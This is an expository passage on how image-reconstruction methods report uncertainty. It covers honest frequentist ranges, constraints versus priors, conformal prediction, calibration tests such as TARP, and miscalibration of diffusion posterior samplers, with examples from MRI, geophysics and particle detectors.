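The theorems of Ohayon, Cohen and their colleagues restrict a method's outputs and the spread of its errors, but not what the method can report about those errors. Realism and honesty therefore conflict only when the method reports a single image and nothing else. Software that always returns (10, 0) could add that the bright pixel has a 90% probability of being on the left. The image would still be false for one object in ten, but the stated probability would be calibrated, and the reader would know the risk. Without that statement, the reader couldn't tell from the image that the bright pixel might be on the right.

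Software can also disclose ambiguity by showing several draws. Jalal and colleagues removed the hair and background from celebrity portraits and used two methods to fill them in. Choosing the most probable reconstruction gave the same washed-out picture every time, while drawing from the posterior gave different pictures. A reader who saw the draws side by side would know that the data did not determine the missing parts.

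*FixAnything* (2026), a system that repairs computer-rendered views of real scenes with a video-generating model, uses such differences to map uncertainty. It repairs each view five times with different random numbers and calculates how much each pixel varies. On one collection of scenes, the quarter of pixels that varied least had a signal-to-noise ratio of 25.7 dB, compared with 14.4 dB for the quarter that varied most. The squared error was roughly 13 times as large for the pixels that varied most.

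Five draws may miss a rare alternative. In the two-pixel example, there is a 59% chance that all five would show (10, 0). The reader would need 29 draws to have a 95% chance of seeing (0, 10) at least once, and about 3,000 if the alternative had a probability of 1 in 1,000. If the reader already knows what to ask, such as whether a particular lesion exists, a stated probability is much more compact than a set of draws.

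Another option is to show the posterior mean with a calibrated range for each pixel. Here that would be (9, 1) with a standard deviation of 3 for both pixels. This shows that the values are uncertain, but the reader can't tell that all the brightness is in one pixel or the other. A range around each pixel of a scan could similarly hide that a whole lesion is either present or absent.

Draws reveal the ambiguity only if the sampler produces the alternatives in roughly the right proportions, and no fast program can do this for every problem. *Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable* (2024) describes artificial problems in which a fast posterior sampler could be used to invert a mathematical function chosen in advance quickly. Cryptographers rely on functions that they believe nobody can invert quickly. Real images may be much easier, but developers can't assume that a sampler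 works correctly just because the theory behind it is correct.

A fixed network can also produce alternatives if its input is changed slightly. Ohayon and colleagues repeatedly made small changes to GFPGAN's input to find outputs as different as possible from the earlier ones, and obtained faces with different hair and even a different apparent sex. Because the search selected for difference, it doesn't show how probable each face is.

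Good realism scores don't guarantee useful draws either. In the experiment with partly hidden faces, the random network without stability training had the best FID of the four versions, but its outputs for the same input hardly varied because, after training, its random numbers had almost no effect on them. A user who ran it 32 times would see almost the same face every time and could conclude that the bottom quarter of a portrait determines the rest.

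## What an honest statement of uncertainty can guarantee

A reconstruction program can report a probability or a range with its image, and either can be right in three senses. Suppose we use the two-pixel instrument, which measures only the sum, on two kinds of object. Half have a sum of 10, and 90% of these are bright on the left. The other half have a sum of 20, and 70% of these are bright on the left.

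A program that always reports an 80% chance of a bright left pixel is calibrated on average, even though it ignores the reading, because 800 of every 1,000 objects (450 + 350) are bright on the left. In *Training Calibrated Conditional Generative Models with a Sample-Only Coverage Loss*, Remy, Rossellini and colleagues (2026) point out that the prior always has correct coverage on average.

A program calibrated for each measurement would have to report 90% for a reading of 10 and 70% for a reading of 20. If its probabilities are right in this sense for every set of possible objects, they equal the true posterior. Nobody can check this directly, since a dataset usually contains only one true object for each measurement.

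Statisticians call a range honest if it reaches its stated coverage for every object in the model set. Imagine scanning one object again and again, with fresh noise each time. If q(x) is the quantity of interest, such as the brightness of the left pixel, an honest 95% range satisfies

P(the range computed from y contains q(x)) ≥ 0.95 for every possible object x

The answer "left" is correct for 90% of the objects that give a reading of 10. But it is wrong in every scan of the object (0, 10), so an honest answer to that reading has to include both sides.

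| Standard | What stays fixed | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated on average | Nothing | The object and the noise |
| Calibrated for each measurement | The measurement | The objects that could have produced it, in their true proportions |
| Honest | The object | The noise |

Honest ranges are also right on average over any mixture of objects, but ranges that are right on average need not be honest, as Batlle, Patil and colleagues (2023) explain in *Optimization-based frequentist confidence intervals for functionals in constrained inverse problems*. However, honesty guarantees nothing about a particular measurement. Suppose a pixel cannot be negative and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The usual 95% range is the reading plus or minus 1.96. If the reading is −3, the whole range is negative and contains no possible value. A completely dark pixel produces an entirely negative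 range in 2.5% of scans, which is within the 5% of failures that the guarantee allows. Walter Burrus, who studied such ranges in the 1960s, called these empty answers "a serious conceptual problem".

### What the data settle without a prior

Many quantities of interest in an image, such as the average brightness of a region, are weighted sums of its pixels, with weights w. Changing the image by a vector v in the null space leaves the noiseless data the same and changes the weighted sum by w · v. If w · v is zero for every such v, the data determine the sum, and statisticians call it estimable.

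The null space of the two-pixel instrument consists of multiples of (1, −1). For these vectors, w · v is zero only when both weights are equal, so the instrument can estimate the sum but not the left pixel alone. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the reading plus or minus 0.196 is an honest 95% range for the sum, and it requires no assumption about the object.

In 1968 the geophysicists George Backus and Freeman Gilbert built a method on this idea. Instead of reconstructing the Earth's interior, they asked which averages of it the data could determine. *Approaches to the Inverse Fourier Transformation with Limited and Discrete Data* (2025) gives their formula, in which the estimate at each point is a weighted sum of the readings, and therefore a blurred average of the true values around that point. Suppose an instrument views four pixels in a row and records x₁ + x₂, x₂ + x₃ and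 x₃ + x₄. No combination of the readings isolates x₂. But a quarter of the first reading plus a quarter of the second gives

¼x₁ + ½x₂ + ¼x₃

which is an average centred on x₂. Its weights show exactly how much blur the answer contains. With noise of 0.1 in each reading, the honest 95% range for this average is about 0.07 either way.

*Emerging Directions in Geophysical Inversion* (2021) credits the theory with "an inherent honesty", because it concentrates on what the data can and cannot constrain. The same review says that the method is little used, perhaps because its results usually can't be the basis for further simulations. A radiologist might similarly object to receiving a set of local averages instead of a picture.

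A specific question, though, may not require a picture. *Linear inference problems with deterministic constraints* (Al-Attar, 2021) gives the example of two large structures deep in the Earth's mantle. The available data are sensitive only to very broad averages of density there, so any map made from them will be too smooth, with errors that are hard to quantify. Geophysicists could instead seek just two numbers, the average density of each structure.

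Even those two numbers are unlikely to be exactly estimable. Al-Attar compares the chance that they are to the chance that a random line through the origin in three-dimensional space lies in a given plane. For almost any question someone wants to ask, part of the weighting falls in the null space.

### Why a constraint is necessary

When a quantity is not estimable, the data alone set no limits on it. Adding 1,000 to the left pixel of any two-pixel object and subtracting 1,000 from the right leaves the distribution of the readings unchanged. An honest 95% range for the left pixel must contain the old value in at least 95% of scans and the new value in at least 95%, so it must contain both in at least 90%. In those scans, the range is at least 1,000 long. The same argument works for a shift of any size, so no finite length is enough. In *Simultaneous Frequentist Calibration of Confidence Regions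 for Multiple Functionals*, Batlle, Patil and colleagues (2025) prove the general result that a finite honest range exists with noise exactly when the quantity would be bounded without noise.

A constraint can supply the missing limits. If neither pixel can be negative and the sum is 10, the left pixel must be between 0 and 10. With noise, the standard method, known as strict bounds, has three steps:

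1. Find all objects that fit the data at the chosen confidence level. For a reading of 10 and noise of 0.1, these are the objects with a sum between 9.8 and 10.2.
2. Discard those that break the constraint.
3. Report the smallest and largest values of the quantity among the remaining objects. For the left pixel, they are 0 and 10.2.

If the constraint is correct, discarding objects that violate it can't discard the true one, so the range remains valid. Burrus and his colleague Bert Rust used nonnegativity as the constraint to obtain finite ranges for gamma-ray and neutron spectra.

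Whether a constraint gives a finite range depends on which directions it blocks. Suppose the instrument measured the difference between the pixels, x₁ − x₂, instead of their sum. Adding the same positive amount to both pixels would leave the reading unchanged without making either negative. A reading of 10 would then mean that the left pixel is at least 10, with no upper limit. Batlle and colleagues turn this into a test that researchers can run before taking data. A quantity has a finite honest range if it stays the same along every null-space direction that can be followed forever without breaking the constraint.

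A finite range can still be useless. In fourfold super-resolution, each measured number is the mean of a patch of 16 pixels. If brightness runs from 0 to 255 and a patch has a mean of 100, any single pixel in it can have any value from 0 to 255, because the other 15 can make up the difference. The honest range is therefore as wide as it was before the measurement. The data narrow it only in very dark patches, with a mean below 16, or very bright ones, with a mean above 239.

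Al-Attar found the same effect in a problem about maps of the globe. A continuous function is known at 250 points, all beneath the sea, and the goal is to find the strength of one worldwide pattern in it. The data alone permit any strength. A limit on the function's size makes the range finite, but the data don't narrow it further, because the function can change sharply to match each measured value and then immediately return to its previous course. Al-Attar expects that the data would help narrow the range if the function's steepness were limited.

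The width of the range depends on how much of the question lies in the null space. The weights for the left pixel, (1, 0), split into (½, ½), which the instrument measures, and (½, −½), which it does not. When the reading is 10, the measured part contributes 5. The unmeasured part contributes at most its length, 0.71, times the length of the object's null-space part. For nonnegative objects with a sum of 10, the object's part has length at most 7.07, so the contribution is at most 5 in either direction, which again gives a range of 0 to 10. A question with only a small part in the null space has a narrow range even under a loose limit on the object's null-space part.

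### Constraints and priors

The statement that the left pixel is between 0 and 10 is a constraint, whereas the statement that it is the bright one with probability 0.9 is a prior, which contains much more information. In *Constraints versus Priors*, Philip Stark (2015) argues that scientists often turn constraints into priors without noticing how much they have added. One of his examples is an X-ray specimen, which must absorb between 0 and 100% of the energy that reaches it. Many analysts would express this as a flat prior, which makes every value in the range equally likely, and call it uninformative. But a flat prior also gives a 90% chance that the specimen absorbs more than a tenth of the energy, which the constraint does not imply.

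An uncertainty range based on a prior that doesn't match the real objects can miss the truth every time. Given a sum of 10, a flat prior on the left pixel produces a central 95% range from 0.25 to 9.75. The left pixel of the real objects in this example is either 0 or 10, so that range never contains the true value, whereas the full range the constraint allows, 0 to 10, always does.

The problem grows with the number of unknowns. *Bayesian and Frequentist Estimation and Inference*, a set of course notes adapted from Stark's paper, considers an object whose length is known only to be at most 1. If the object has 1,000 components, a flat prior over all permitted objects assigns a 99.996% probability to lengths above 0.99. Similarly, an independent flat prior from 0 to 255 on each pixel of a 256 by 256 image implies, before any scan, that the average brightness of the whole image is almost certainly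 between 126 and 129.

A posterior also doesn't show how much of its information came from the data. The notes repeat an example from the statistician Lucien Le Cam, in which an analyst reports a posterior, tightly concentrated around one half, for the chance that a coin lands heads. The analyst might have started with a flat prior and tossed the coin 200 times, or might have started with that same distribution and never tossed it. The 90% in the two-pixel example came from the prior, because the reading did not change it.

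Stark's criticism applies most strongly to priors chosen for convenience. A prior learned from thousands of scans is a claim about how often different anatomies occur, and researchers can test it on new patients. When it is accurate, ignoring it wastes information, because a doctor treating many patients would rather know that 90% of such objects are bright on the left than only that both sides are possible. But the earlier problem with rare abnormalities remains, because a few hundred test patients may include none.

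A program can report both kinds of statement. When the sum is 10, every prior that respects the constraint puts the left pixel between 0 and 10, but the 90% figure changes with the prior. If the program attributes the range to the data and the constraint, and the probability to the training examples, readers can decide how far to trust each.

### Why honest ranges stay wide for simple objects

In general, a range that is honest over a large model set cannot also become short whenever the object is simple, for instance a uniform patch of tissue. Low (1997) showed this in *On nonparametric confidence intervals*, and Cai and Low (2004) showed it more generally in *An Adaptation Theory for Nonparametric Confidence Intervals*.

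Their argument compares a simple object with a complicated one that produces almost the same data. When the complicated object is the true one, an honest 95% range must contain its value in at least 95% of scans. The data from the simple object look nearly the same, so the range must usually contain the complicated object's value then too. It has to stretch from one value to the other even though the true object is simple. If the two values differ by Δ and the two sets of measurements are s standard deviations of noise apart, Cai and Low's bound is

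average length ≥ Δ × (0.95 − Φ(s − 1.645))

whenever the right-hand side is positive. Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below t.

In the two-pixel instrument with a weak extra channel, (10, 0) and (0, 10) gave readings 0.02 apart. With noise of 0.02, s is 1 and an honest 95% range for the left pixel must have an average length of at least 6.9. With noise of 0.01, the minimum falls to 3.1, and it reaches zero only when the noise is down to about 0.006. These limits hold for both objects, even though nine in ten objects are like (10, 0), because an honest range must also have 95% coverage for objects like (0, 10).

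Cai and Low also asked how fast an honest range for a curve's height at one point shrinks as noisy measurements accumulate. If the height can change by at most a fixed multiple of the distance moved, the length of the best range is inversely proportional to the cube root of the amount of data, so 4,096 times as much data makes the range 16 times shorter. If the model set also includes rougher curves, whose height can change in proportion to the square root of the distance, the range shrinks only with the fourth root, and the same increase in data makes it 8 times shorter. This slower rate applies even if the true curve is one of the smooth ones, because the data can't rule out a narrow bump at the point of interest.

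One exception is a curve known to fall steadily from left to right. It cannot have a bump, and the heights on either side of a point limit the height there. Cai and Low constructed ranges for such curves that are honest over the whole model set and still shrink at nearly the best possible speed for each degree of smoothness, apart from a constant factor.

A small lesion is a bump of this kind. Radiologists could get short honest ranges by excluding bumps from the model set, but that would also exclude the lesions they are looking for. Sparse recovery has the same difficulty, because its error bound is small only if the object is nearly sparse, and the data can't always confirm that.

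But some of the width is avoidable, because strict bounds cover every possible question about the object at once, and someone with a single question needs less. In 1965 Burrus proposed shorter ranges for a single weighted sum of nonnegative values. In one particle-physics application they were about half as long. Rust and Dianne O'Leary published a proof in 1994 that these ranges kept their stated coverage, but other researchers found a mistake in it. Batlle and colleagues later disproved the claim with a counterexample, so for some objects the ranges contain the truth less often than stated. Batlle and colleagues also worked out how much to widen the ranges to reach the stated coverage, and the widened ranges can still be shorter than strict bounds.

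### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives up honesty for a guarantee that is much easier to obtain. It works with any trained network because it treats the network as a black box. Suppose a hospital wants a 90% range for the average brightness of one region in accelerated MRI scans.

1. The developers set aside a calibration set, here 499 patients who have complete scans and whose images played no part in training.
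2. They remove lines from each scan, run the network, and give the patient a score that measures how wrong the result is. The score here is the error in the region's brightness, ignoring its sign.
3. They sort the scores and take the 450th smallest as the threshold, because 450 is 90% of 499 + 1. Suppose it is 12 grey levels.
4. For each new patient, the software reports the brightness in the reconstruction plus or minus 12.

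If the new patient comes from the same population, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 500 places in the combined ranking. In 450 of them it is no larger than the threshold, so the range contains the truth with at least 90% probability. This guarantee holds for any network, noise or prior, though a worse network produces larger scores and therefore wider ranges.

The same steps work for a whole image. If the network supplies a rough error bar for every pixel, the score can be the factor by which the developers must stretch the bars to contain the true values of 95% of the pixels. The stretched bars then contain the true values of at least 95% of the pixels in at least 90% of images. Cohen and colleagues list several other versions for image restoration, including masks that highlight uncertain regions and a method that accounts for the spatial relationships between pixels.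 CHEM, the 2025 measure that Li and colleagues tested on pictures of galaxies, sets its 90% error ranges for wavelet patterns this way.

### Where the conformal guarantee stops

The 90% is an average over patients. Suppose the two-pixel software always returns the posterior mean, (9, 1), and its developers calibrate an 80% range for the left pixel on 99 objects. About 90 of the objects are bright on the left and score 1, while the others score 9. The threshold is the 80th smallest score, which is almost certain to be 1, so the software reports a range from 8 to 10. This range contains the truth for 90% of objects, more than the developers asked for, but misses it for every object that is bright on the right. If they ask for 95% instead, the threshold will usually be 9, and the range will cover everything from 0 to 10, which the constraint already implied.

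The ranges could miss the truth in every patient with a rare abnormality and still satisfy the guarantee. Remy and colleagues note that no method can guarantee coverage for each measurement without assumptions about the distribution of the data. Developers can calibrate separately for groups such as children and adults, but each group needs its own calibration set of at least 9 patients for a 90% range and 99 for a 99% range.

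They can also set separate thresholds for patients with and without a lesion, and report each answer that passes its own group's test. This protects patients with lesions as a group. But if the data can't distinguish the two groups, guaranteeing that the report includes the correct answer at least 90% of the time in each group means the software must report both answers at least 80% of the time.

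The guarantee also requires new cases to resemble the calibration set. If another hospital's objects are bright on the right nine times in ten, the range from 8 to 10 contains the truth for only 10% of them. A new scanner or a different mix of diseases can have a similar effect. The calibration set must also include the true objects, which hospitals can approximate with complete scans. Geophysicists cannot calibrate this way because they have no collection of planets with known interiors. Honest ranges don't need a calibration set or similar cases, but as Batlle and colleagues stress, they do require a known forward operator, a known noise distribution and a correct constraint.

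Ranges for individual pixels can also satisfy their guarantee without answering the doctor's question. A lesion of 5 by 5 pixels occupies 0.04% of a 256 by 256 image. If the guarantee counts the share of pixels whose ranges contain the truth, the ranges can be wrong at all 25 lesion pixels and barely change that share. Even if each of the 25 ranges contains the truth 95% of the time, the chance that all of them do may be much lower, and would be 28% if their errors were independent.

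Wide ranges can also hide that a whole lesion is either present or absent, as they did with the bright pixel. To find out which, developers have to calibrate the lesion's presence directly, with "lesion" and "no lesion" as the possible answers. They must also choose the question before they see the results, because a guarantee for that question does not cover the most alarming detail someone later notices in the image.

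## Whether reported uncertainties match actual errors

A doctor can judge how likely each possibility is from a set of sampled images only if the sampler produces each one about as often as its posterior probability implies. Suppose a lesion has a 30% posterior probability, but the sampler draws it in only 3 of 100 images. Every image may look real and fit the data, yet the doctor would underestimate the probability of a lesion. Developers can't compare the 100 images with the true posterior, because each test scan comes with only one true object. They can only check whether the draws and the true objects agree statistically over many scans.

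### Ranking the truth among the draws

If a sampler draws from the correct posterior, the true object behaves like one more draw. Developers can compute a number from each image, such as the brightness of a region, and sort the true value together with the values from 99 draws. The true value is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places, so over many scans its ranks should form a flat histogram. If the draws are too similar, the true value often falls outside their range and the ranks pile up at both ends, while draws that vary too much make the ranks pile up in the middle.

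A coverage curve shows much the same information. For each stated level, such as 50% or 90%, it plots how often the sampler's range at that level contains the true value. A calibrated sampler follows the diagonal, and an overconfident one falls below it. In the earlier example of a single noisy pixel, where the true value and the noise both have a variance of 1, the posterior has a standard deviation of 0.71. A sampler with the right average but half that spread would produce 90% ranges that contain the true value only 59% of the time.

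These checks average over readings, so a sampler that ignores the reading and draws from the prior can pass them. Its 90% range would always be −1.64 to 1.64, and 90% of the true values lie in this range because they come from the same prior. But the range contains the true value 98% of the time when the reading is 0, which is common, and only 58% of the time when it is 3, which is rare. Such differences cancel out in the average over all readings.

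### Random reference points

The brightness of one region ignores the rest of the image. In 2023 Lemos and colleagues introduced a test for whole images called TARP, short for tests of accuracy with random points. Remy and colleagues break it into four steps:

1. Choose a reference point for the measurement. This can be any image.
2. Put a ball around the reference point, just large enough to reach the true object.
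3. Find the share of the sampler's draws that lie inside the ball.
4. Repeat this for many test scans and check that the shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If 30 of 100 draws are closer to the reference point than the true object is, the share is 0.3. With a correct sampler, about 30% of scans have a share of 0.3 or less. TARP requires only draws, which suits diffusion models. An older test uses the most probable region under the sampler, which requires the probability density of each image, and many generative models can't supply that.

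Lemos and colleagues showed that a sampler has the correct posterior if it passes the test for every way of assigning reference points to measurements. But in their experiments they chose the reference points without regard to the measurement, and Remy and colleagues point out that a sampler that ignores the measurement and draws from the prior also passes this version. It passes because, around a fixed reference point, the ball that holds 30% of the prior's draws is the same for every measurement and also holds 30% of all true objects.

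A wrong sampler can still pass when the reference point depends on the measurement, because errors for different measurements can cancel. Remy and colleagues give an example with two equally common measurements. With one set of reference points, balls that hold half of the draws contain the truth 70% of the time for measurement A and 30% for measurement B. The average is 50%, so the sampler passes. A second set gives 60% and 40%, so the sampler passes again. But using the first set for A and the second for B gives an average of 55%, which exposes the error. Remy and colleagues proved that switching between sets in this way exposes every wrong sampler, provided that the reference points can fall anywhere, the posteriors are smooth, and the test data are unlimited.

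### Why diffusion samplers misjudge the spread

Diffusion samplers only approximate the correction that steers each step towards the measurements, because the exact correction takes too long to compute. The exact correction depends on how probable the measurements are, averaged over every clean image that the current noisy one could turn into. DPS instead computes this probability for a single image, the mean of those clean images. Other methods use a Gaussian distribution around the mean.

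Steering can have the wrong strength, as a small example shows. Suppose the objects are again (10, 0) and (0, 10), but the instrument now measures the left pixel with a noise level of 1 and reads 10. The object is almost certainly (10, 0). Let w be the probability of (10, 0) given only the current noisy image. The probability of the reading is then proportional to w. The correct steering strength is the derivative of the logarithm of this probability with respect to w, which is 1/w. DPS predicts a left pixel of 10w and steers with strength 100(1 − w). The Gaussian method divides this by 1 + 100w(1 − w), the variance it predicts for the reading.

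| Chance of (10, 0), w | Correct strength | DPS | Gaussian method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 50 | 1.9 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 90 | 9 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 100 | 91 |

DPS steers the image 25 times too hard when both objects are equally likely. Once the image has strayed towards (0, 10), both methods steer it about a tenth as hard as they should. The image may then never return, in which case the software produces an object that the reading rules out.

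Burns and Fridovich-Keil found failures like this in a series of test problems. They replaced the learned prior with a finite set of examples, which turns an average that can't be computed into a sum. They could then closely approximate the posterior at every intermediate step and compare popular samplers with it. Even with a linear instrument and a single-peaked posterior, the Gaussian methods sometimes returned objects that were likely under the prior but inconsistent with the measurement. Burns and Fridovich-Keil attribute this to an overestimated spread at intermediate steps. DPS ended with accurate averages in these problems, but its spread was wrong throughout.

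With nonlinear instruments, DPS missed some possible objects and returned others that the data excluded. Where it found the right candidates, it often gave them the wrong weights. Adjusting how strongly DPS follows the data helped in some problems, but setting this too high could make all the draws collapse onto one candidate, sometimes a false one.

More training would not have prevented these errors, because the samplers had the exact prior. The test problems were far simpler than real scans, so they don't show how often such failures would occur in hospitals. Burns and Fridovich-Keil warn that a sampler could produce a tumour-free image from measurements of a tumour, and that a person would struggle to notice because raw MRI data are hard to read by eye. Software could catch that error by checking the image against the data. The same check could not detect wrong weights if all the candidates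 fit the data.

Samplers can also be overconfident because they treat the forward operator as exactly known. Suppose the sum-measuring instrument has noise of 0.1 and its sensitivity varies by 5% from day to day. For an object with a sum of 10, the readings scatter by about 0.51, so a sampler that allows only for the noise reports about a fifth of the correct spread. *Diffusion Posterior Sampling with Uncertain Forward Models* (Shangguan and Goyal, 2026) widens the assumed noise only in the directions that such variations can explain. On motion-blurred photographs, this cut the mean squared error by 51 to 92% in samplers that had assumed an average blur. It also improved scores computed on the draws as a set, for every sampler and application in the paper's main comparison. Those scores depend on accuracy as well as correct spread, so the improvement alone doesn't show that the draws became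 calibrated.

### No fast method for every problem

Better approximations can't solve every case. *Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable* proves that if one-way functions (the hard-to-invert functions used in cryptography) exist, then on some problems every posterior sampler takes time that grows faster than any power of the problem's size, even though sampling from the prior is fast.

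A simple case shows how sampling from a posterior can require inverting a function. Let each object consist of a random number s and the value f(s) of a one-way function. Anyone can produce such objects quickly by choosing s and computing f(s). If an instrument records only f(s), a posterior draw must include an s that gives the recorded value, and finding one means inverting f.

Under a stronger assumption, the paper shows that no method does essentially better than rejection sampling, which draws objects from the prior, simulates the measurement of each, and keeps those that match the actual measurement. If one object in 2¹⁰⁰ matches, finding one takes about 10³⁰ draws.

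Some guarantees are still possible. *Provable Diffusion Posterior Sampling for Bayesian Inversion* (Chang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single guess at each step with a random search for clean images that fit both the current noisy image and the measurement, and averages the results. Chang and colleagues proved a limit on how far the draws can be from the correct posterior, even if the posterior has several peaks. This doesn't contradict the hardness result, because the limit depends on how accurate the learned prior is and how badly it disagrees with the measurement. Very unusual anatomy would tend to cause such a disagreement.

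### Samplers tested against known answers

A calorimeter in a particle detector measures the energy that particles deposit in a grid of cells called towers, some of which stop working. Raj and Esha (2026), in *Statistical validation of calorimeter inpainting with generative diffusion priors*, tested four samplers for filling such gaps, all using the same diffusion model. They took 1,000 simulated images of collisions between gold nuclei, each 24 by 64 towers, and hid an 8-by-8 square of towers in each image. Each sampler filled each square 50 times.

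For each image, Raj and Esha took the true mean energy in the square, subtracted the average of the 50 fills and divided by the fills' standard deviation. If a sampler is calibrated, the results average 0 and have a standard deviation of 1. The last column below gives the coverage of a 90% range, calculated from their figures by assuming that the results are Gaussian.

| Sampler | Average | Standard deviation | Implied coverage of a 90% range |
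|---|---|---|---|
| DDNM | 0.01 | 1.03 | 89% |
| RePaint | 0.01 | 1.09 | 87% |
| Gradient-guided | 0.11 | 1.21 | 82% |
| DDRM | −0.36 | 1.24 | 80% |

DDRM was overconfident at every stated level and overestimated the missing energy. It was the worst calibrated of the four methods, but its fills varied about 13% less than those of DDNM, the null-space method of Wang and colleagues. A user who took agreement between draws as a sign of reliability would therefore have preferred DDRM.

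Raj and Esha also compared the true energy with the average of the fills across images. The slope should be 1, and it was 1.02 for DDNM, 0.95 for RePaint and DDRM, and 0.76 for the gradient-guided method. A sampler that merely copied the prior would have a slope near zero, a failure that coverage curves can miss.

The true images came from the same diffusion model that the samplers used as their prior, so the prior was exactly right and any miscalibration had to come from the sampling methods. For the same reason, the study can't show how well the diffusion model describes a real detector.

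For real measurements, nobody knows the correct posterior. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead use the slope of its logarithm, which they can estimate from the forward operator, the noise level and the diffusion model. For the noisy pixel with a reading of 0, the posterior has a variance of 0.5 and the slope at x is −x/0.5. Over correct draws, x times the slope averages −1. If the draws had half the correct standard deviation, it would average −0.25. Their proposed score is the largest departure of any average in a family of such averages from its correct value, so lower is better.

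They first tested the score on simulated problems with a known posterior. In one of them, draws from the true posterior had a root-mean-square error of 1.13 and a score of 0.35, which was above zero only because the number of draws was finite. The method RED-Diff had a slightly smaller error, 1.11, so it would rank above a perfect sampler on error alone, but its score was 1.57 and its draws represented the posterior poorly.

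In a more realistic task, the software reconstructs an object from the waves it scatters to 180 receivers. Accuracy was again a poor guide to how well reported uncertainties matched actual errors. DDNM was the most accurate of the nine methods, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 35.1 dB, but its uncertainty score was 5.0. The best score, 1.9, came from the method with the second-lowest accuracy, 27.4 dB. In MRI, RED-Diff had both the best accuracy and the best score of the five methods tested, so the two measures don't always conflict.

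The methods' rankings also change with the problem. DDNM scored better than DDRM in the scattering task, which had almost no noise, and was better calibrated in the noiseless detector study. DDRM scored better in the simulated problem with substantial noise (0.51, against 1.23 for DDNM), probably in part because DDNM's basic form assumes noiseless data. Developers therefore can't rely on a calibration result from another instrument.

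A low value of Qiu and colleagues' score can show that the draws resemble possible objects, but it can't confirm the odds between two very different ones, which matters for lesions. If the posterior consists of two separate clouds around (10, 0) and (0, 10), the slope of the log density inside each cloud is almost the same whether the clouds have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.5 and 0.5.

### Separating ambiguity from noise

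A doctor who learns that a detail is uncertain may also want to know whether a better scan would help. *Separating Intrinsic Ambiguity from Estimation Uncertainty in Deep Generative Models* (Guo, Deng and Grover, 2026) splits the uncertainty about the null-space part of an object into two pieces. One would remain even if the registered part were known perfectly, and the other arises because noise leaves the registered part uncertain too.

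In the earlier example with two kinds of object, sums of 10 and 20 are equally common, and 90% of objects with a sum of 10 and 70% of those with a sum of 20 are bright on the left. An object scores 1 if it is bright on the left and 0 otherwise. The variance of this score is 0.09 when the sum is 10 and 0.21 when it is 20, or 0.15 on average. If noise hid the sum completely, the variance would be 0.16, so removing all the noise would reduce it by only 0.01. Reducing it further would take an instrument that measures something other than the sum.

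Guo and colleagues use two networks. The first estimates the registered part from the measurement, and the second samples null-space parts to go with it. During testing, they give the second network the true registered part, so any remaining variation in its output is its estimate of the inherent ambiguity. For knee MRI scans that measure a quarter of the frequencies, this produces two maps. One shows where the skipped frequencies leave the image undetermined, which calls for measuring more frequency lines. The other includes the effect of noise, which repeated scanning could reduce.

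The maps are estimates from a trained network, so they can be wrong. Guo and colleagues showed this with electroencephalography (EEG), in which 60 sensors on the scalp record activity from 4,699 possible sources in the brain. They compared two versions of the second network on 450 simulated cases. The reconstructions were almost equally accurate, with correlations to the truth of 0.698 and 0.693. But when they ranked the size of the true null-space part among the sizes of the draws, they found that one version's draws were systematically too large and the other's too small.

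The version with draws that were too large produced a convincing map, with more uncertainty deep in the brain, where EEG is less sensitive. An expert who looked only at the map would probably have approved it. The ranking test requires true objects and, in its present form, a known linear operator.

### Training for coverage

Remy and colleagues turn the TARP test into part of the training. At each training step, the software generates several draws for every measurement in a batch and chooses a number of rules for placing reference points, including rules that switch between two placements. For each rule, it computes

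∫₀¹ (F(α) − α)² dα

where F(α) is the fraction of scans in which the ball holds a share of the draws no larger than α. This is zero if the shares are spread evenly. The software averages the result over the rules and adds it to the usual training loss. Squaring the gap for each rule before averaging prevents an excess under one rule from cancelling a shortfall under another.

Training also requires calculating how a small change in the network would change the loss. The number of draws inside a ball can't be used for this, because it stays the same until a draw crosses the edge. Remy and colleagues therefore count a draw near the edge as partly inside.

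They tested the method on the scattering task, on MRI and on a fluid-flow problem. They also evaluated it with Mira, a score it was not trained on, which is about 0.67 for a calibrated model and lower for an overconfident one. Before the new training, the models scored between 0.51 and 0.61, and more training of the ordinary kind did not fix this.

The coverage loss brought all three models into the range expected of a calibrated one. Two older losses, which reward draws for being close to the truth and for differing from each other, did so only for fluid flow. In the scattering task, the coverage loss reached 0.68, while the older losses reached 0.53 and 0.57. The coverage loss also made the draws 15 to 58% more varied. The accuracy of their average stayed the same in two problems and fell by 0.8 dB in MRI. Single draws lost 0.35 to 1.9 dB, as expected when a sampler no longer understates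 the real uncertainty.

The new loss passed Mira, but its coverage was still inaccurate. On the TARP curve, the gap between stated and actual coverage averaged 28 percentage points in the scattering task and 11 in fluid flow. These gaps were smaller than the best older loss's 35 and 17 points, but a user still could not rely on the scattering model's stated probabilities. In MRI, the loss that scored best on Mira was not the one that scored best on TARP.

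The MRI result also depended on the number of steps in the sampler. Remy and colleagues trained with 20 steps. When they ran the MRI model with 100 or 500, which normally gives a more exact result, it became overconfident again, more so than the model trained without the coverage loss. They suggest that the model had partly learned to compensate for the errors of the 20-step sampler. In the other two problems, the models remained calibrated when the number of steps changed.

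### Patients unlike the test set

All these results are averages over test cases, so, like conformal guarantees, they can hide a small group for which the sampler always fails. If 1 patient in 1,000 has had a particular operation and the 90% ranges miss the truth for every such patient, overall coverage falls only to 89.9%. A test on 1,000 patients could not reliably detect that drop, because chance alone moves the measured coverage by about one percentage point.

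Testing this group separately could reveal a large error with only a few patients. If the 90% ranges were calibrated for the group, they would miss in all three of three patients only once in 1,000 tries. Detecting a smaller error, such as a drop in coverage from 90% to 80%, would take about 70 patients. But developers have to think of the group in advance and find enough complete scans.

Tests that need no true images don't solve this problem. Qiu and colleagues trained a diffusion model on one collection of lung CT scans and used it to reconstruct an image from another collection, taken from cancer patients. All five methods were less accurate than on a familiar image, by 1.8 to 6.7 dB. They report that the posterior score consistently worsened too, but in their results it worsened for only three methods and improved slightly for the other two, including DPS. The score measures agreement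 with the posterior that the learned prior implies, so it can't be relied on to detect that the prior no longer suits the patient.

It is fair to test a sampler on groups of patients defined by what doctors know before the scan, such as age or past surgery, but not on groups defined by what the scan is supposed to find. Even a perfect sampler, whose probabilities are exactly right for the data it received, misses nearly every rare lesion that leaves no trace in the data, so it would fail a test limited to patients with such lesions.

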